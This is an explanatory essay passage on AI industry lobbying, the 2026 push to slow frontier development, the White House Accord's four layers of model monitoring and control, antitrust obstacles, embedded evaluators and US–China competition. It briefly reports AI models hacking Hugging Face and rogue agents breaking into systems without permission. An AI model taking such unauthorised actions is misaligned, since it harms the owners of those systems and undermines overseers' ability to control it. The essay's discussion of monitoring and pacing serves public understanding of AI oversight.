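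Cowgill, Prat and Valletti tested the link in *Political Power and Market Power*, using data on American mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They first compared companies' lobbying before and after mergers. Because something else, such as a coming change in regulation, might lead a company both to merge and to lobby more, they also used a shift-share design, which estimates a company's exposure to mergers from wider merger trends. With both methods, lobbying rose substantially after mergers and stayed higher. Trade associations also lobbied more. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

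This supports the view that concentration increases lobbying, at least on issues where an industry is united. But it can't explain the recent growth in AI lobbying, since the leading frontier developers have not merged with one another. Spending rose while they were competing hard and while Congress and the states were considering more rules, which gave companies of every size a reason to hire lobbyists.

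Election spending followed a different pattern, with the industry divided. Public First emerged as a counterweight to Leading the Future, and in the Bores race the two networks spent $23 million on opposite sides of a House primary. Their donors disagreed about regulation, but nothing in the race would have moved customers between OpenAI and Anthropic.

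## The attempt to slow AI development together in 2026

While donors connected to OpenAI and Anthropic were funding opposite sides of the midterm elections, hundreds of the two companies' employees signed the same letter. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in late July 2026 and signed by 1,224 employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Over the next four months, the leaders of rival companies made similar statements, and some acted on them.

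### From a staff letter to the chief executives

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stressed that the employees wanted governments and companies to prepare so that they could slow down later if they had to, and were not asking for an immediate slowdown. That modest aim helped attract senior people, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By a count Mowshowitz quoted, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He found xAI's absence conspicuous.

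Anthropic had already called in early June for a way to pause AI development in several countries at once. A few days later OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that both companies endorsed the July letter and that Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer, which made the danger much less theoretical.

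On September 12 the head of a leading developer asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer, and might soon outrun people's ability to control it. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. With current models to study, he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

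1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains models and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
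3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and to find ways of verifying them.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that Musk and Hassabis expressed support too. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, described Hassabis's support as more cautious. Altman soon added that pacing meant accepting slower progress than a company could otherwise make, not stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

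On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. His remarks, reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), did not mention a shared limit on the speed of development. The day before, Trump had dismissed fears of a catastrophe as "a hoax".

### What the White House Accord requires

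Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* described the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission.
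2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

On December 3 officials and the companies set dates for this work, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31 the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim for each board committee to meet by then.

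Companies face no penalty for missing these dates and do not have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* pointed out. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, but the Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore pick a lenient auditor, as New York's drivers could pick a lenient garage. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

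Gan's objection to the Accord would hold even if every auditor were strict. The signatories promised to control their models however fast they develop them, and the prize for getting ahead is the same. Stricter controls could make the race faster, since developers in Gan's model use some of the added safety to speed up. The controls could still slow development if companies had to finish an audit before starting the next training run, but none of the four layers requires this.

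Auditors might still reduce the pressure to race by revealing when a company is secretly ahead, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. But this would work only if rivals learned what the auditors found, and the Accord lets companies keep the findings private.

### The proposals of November 30

On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both returned to the subject, this time discussing limits on AI's capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and set a pace for frontier development as a whole. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed a danger threshold without matching safeguards.

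The limit on self-improvement would require a developer that trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The wait would give people time to study the model.

A fixed waiting period slows development proportionally more as development speeds up. If a developer needed 120 days to build a model, and each new model halved the time needed for the next, the first four models would take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days. A 60-day pause before each one would make the first take 1.5 times as long and the fourth five times as long. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

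In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal built on an essay Pachocki had published a week earlier.

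Amodei's waiting period would be easier to enforce, because an inspector would only have to check what a company did with a model before a set date. Limits based on capability could follow the danger more closely, but companies would first have to agree on how to measure capability. Both proposals need a law or an agreement that does not yet exist. The next day, Altman predicted that progress, which had accelerated sharply in 2026, would accelerate again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

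### What the companies gave up

Delaying a model is better evidence that a company will slow down than publishing an essay, which it can do without changing its plans. There were several such delays in 2026. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, quotes Amodei as later saying that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In the summer, Anthropic also paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after security incidents of its own, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

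Besides its two-week pause in August, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Anthropic announced its longest list of measures on November 30. It had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, with an exception for safety work. It put off the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today reported that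 Anthropic was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The companies launched models and raised money throughout the same period.

| 2026 | Pauses and restrictions | Launches and fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for a way to pause development worldwide | Anthropic files for a stock market listing and releases Claude Fable 5; SpaceX, which owns xAI, raises $75 billion |
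| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | – |
| September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models and withdraws the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | Anthropic gives outside evaluators greater access | Google begins to release its Gemini 4 models; Anthropic publishes its share prospectus |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model and introduces the 14-day wait | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and lists on the stock market; OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra; Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

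In early June, Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing, called for a coordinated slowdown and released Fable 5 within eight days, according to The Next Web. Its November listing raised $81 billion, the most ever for such an offering, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. WGCU reported $107 billion, which probably includes the shares that other technology companies bought at the same time.

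Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan website Freedom Bunker. A Google executive had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. Google appears not to have paused as OpenAI and Anthropic did, so it had a chance to gain ground on both.

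It is hard to say how much Anthropic lost by waiting six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. The company's own safety policy did not clearly oblige it to wait, since its promises to delay apply only when rivals are far behind or have shown that they are careful. The delay is therefore some evidence that a company can choose caution when its competitors are close.

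But outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. Only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches conceded that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring lawsuits. The products that already earn money still arrived on time, and smaller research projects continued.

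The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Some of that rise came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. Even so, the rise gives other chief executives little reason to fear that a short delay will frighten shareholders. A delay long enough to lose customers might have a different effect.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If several companies would be safer slowing down together, they could sign a contract to do so, but in the United States that contract could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

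A pact to slow down looks like a restriction of output, which Felstead notes is one of the practices the Sherman Act was meant to stop. If three developers agreed to train no stronger model until they could all monitor one reliably, they might be trying to prevent a disaster, but they would also be competing sellers agreeing to withhold a better product. A company that delays a model on its own, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem because it makes no agreement.

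Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk, because companies can argue that the benefits of joint safety tests, accident reports and common technical standards outweigh any harm to competition. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests this may have been because work on unreleased models seemed more likely to attract regulators' attention.

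The same distinction may explain why the companies seem to disagree about the law. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. All three can be right if Lehane and Altman meant shared standards and Amodei meant limits on speed.

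Lawyers' advice may stop companies from making an agreement that a court would eventually approve. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission used to publish guidelines on when competitors may work together, but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead suggests that the agencies could issue new ones covering AI safety, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

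An existing law on joint research gives qualifying projects the benefit of the rule of reason and limits the damages they might owe, but it would not solve the problem because it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress allow such restrictions when a specific danger justifies them, as long as the process is public, temporary and open to review.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, made a narrower proposal in Congress. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. By mid-September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal. As described there, it would protect companies that warn one another of a danger but not companies that agree to stop training because of it.

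A law that set the same limit on the pace of AI development for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be following a public rule instead of a private agreement. It would also be closer to the common limit that slows developers in Gan's model. This is one reason companies that compete so hard keep asking Washington to act.

### Can one careful company pull the others up?

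Until such a law exists, Anthropic relies on what Amodei calls a race to the top. In its strongest form, the theory is meant to work even if other companies don't share Anthropic's concerns and nobody signs an agreement. Anthropic develops safety methods that competitors can copy cheaply. Its good practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match them to hire those people. It also publishes what it learns about the dangers, which helps the public and governments put pressure on everyone.

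Amodei supports this with an example from recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate such effects because they happen without any central plan.

Competition for staff should spread cheap, visible safeguards more easily than long pauses. Suppose a safety practice costs a company $20 million a year, and without it the company loses ten researchers, each worth $5 million a year to it. Copying the practice would prevent a $50 million loss, so even a manager indifferent to safety would do it. If the practice were a long delay that cost $2 billion in sales, the company would have to lose 400 such researchers before copying it made financial sense.

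Amodei has not named the practices or the companies in his recruiting example, so outsiders cannot verify it. Mowshowitz liked the idea but suggested that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices even if those practices did not decide their choice of employer, which would give other employers a false impression.

The public record shows which practices spread.

| Practice | Who started it | What rivals did | Other possible reasons |
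|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a powerful chatbot | Anthropic, 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later | – |
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others published their own | Governments sought such commitments |
| Pausing training after an incident | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic paused some training | Anthropic had incidents of its own |
| Embedding outside evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI made the same promise within days | Public alarm after the summer's incidents |
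| Delaying a model and waiting before it helps build the next | Anthropic, November 2026 | No known response by early December | Too early to judge |

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. It held the chatbot back for further testing, partly to avoid starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI, its main rival, launched ChatGPT, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

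Safety frameworks like Anthropic's spread much further, but governments had also encouraged them, so it is difficult to separate the effect of competition from that of diplomacy. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic said that more than 16 companies had committed to following safety plans before the meeting.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks but added clauses that let them respond to less careful competitors, and Anthropic weakened its own policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when the company released a model under the third level in May 2025, it had set thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic said that a 2024 revision had already replaced the original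 system.

The promise to admit embedded evaluators fits Amodei's theory best. Anthropic made it first, and OpenAI, its closest rival, followed within days, before any government had asked for it. OpenAI would have looked less careful than Anthropic if it had refused, and hundreds of its employees had just signed a letter about safety. But OpenAI also needed to restore trust after its security incident, and no public document shows that it was worried about losing staff or customers to Anthropic. Competition probably contributed to OpenAI's promise, but the incident alone could have led to it.

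Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to go faster by building more powerful models, even as its safety work encourages them to be more careful. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field and that the race to the top works to some extent for a company in second place, but he replies that a leader can do more to raise the others' standards.

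This reply needs evidence that the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and the cases above do not provide it. OpenAI made its promise on evaluators when Anthropic was ahead in revenue, but other companies had copied Anthropic's safety framework while Anthropic was still a small start-up. Anthropic's lead may have helped with evaluators, but it was not necessary for every improvement.

### Should the companies police themselves?

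Embedded evaluators are outsiders placed inside a company to check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic compares them to the officials who work inside banks. In October it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November.

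Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) rejects the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines, whereas a company that invites evaluators can also send them away. Karpf adds that Anthropic offers entry-level staff about $400,000, so an evaluator working alongside them for a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

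METR's first major report from inside Anthropic gives some support to each side. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that was only protecting its host would be unlikely to have published these findings. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz concluded that the companies had not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly to protect trade secrets.

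Karpf also accused Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself and of favouring only rules that help Anthropic. The first charge has been harder to sustain since November, when Amodei wrote in an essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and called for compulsory tests, legal liability and a power to block models. The second is the familiar charge of regulatory capture, which Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, renewed in response to the essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that established companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the power to stop AI.

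A slowdown could also serve as a cartel even if its supporters are sincere. Developers that agree to go slowly can spend less on computing power and sell their current models for longer. In Gan's model, the slow common pace that reduces the danger also earns the developers the highest joint profit. Altman said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that it had been hard to find a way of slowing down that would not look like collusion or let the largest developers close the market to competitors. He also thought that some people might be using real dangers, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies.

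A public rule could reduce this risk by limiting only the training of more capable models, leaving companies free to compete on price and service, and expiring unless officials found that the danger remained. Companies would still have an interest in a slower race, but it would be harder for them to use safety as an excuse for higher prices.

### Is slowing down enough, and will China wait?

Some critics think the companies are asking for far too little. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the July letter for "softpedaling" a danger that could destroy civilisation. He argued that if experts disagreed this way about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could control AI that was improving itself. On this view, a six-week delay only postpones the disaster unless researchers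 use it to find a method of control they now lack.

Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought that a stronger text would have attracted fewer and less influential signatories. Amodei instead replied that he believes developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Mowshowitz noted that Amodei had not explained why he was confident that Anthropic could build AI safely, or how the company would recognise that it could not.

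China is also the main reason the US government gives for refusing to slow down. Trump said at the signing of the Accord that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, Alberto reported. If each government believes the other will use any pause to get ahead, both will refuse to pause, as the companies would without a common rule.

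Amodei answers that the United States has some time to spare. He puts its lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Waiting 90 days after each of several successive models could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind, which would leave even less time, though it compared only released models, not those companies were still using privately.

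To protect the lead, Amodei wants to keep strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement on safety. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. But China has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI, and a loss of control in either country could harm both. Altman has said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

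Anthropic's June proposal for a pause would have applied only if developers in several countries paused together and could verify that the others had stopped. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that such a pause would require both the United States and China to take part. So far the two governments have taken smaller steps, such as moving in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help them contain an accident, but neither country would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.
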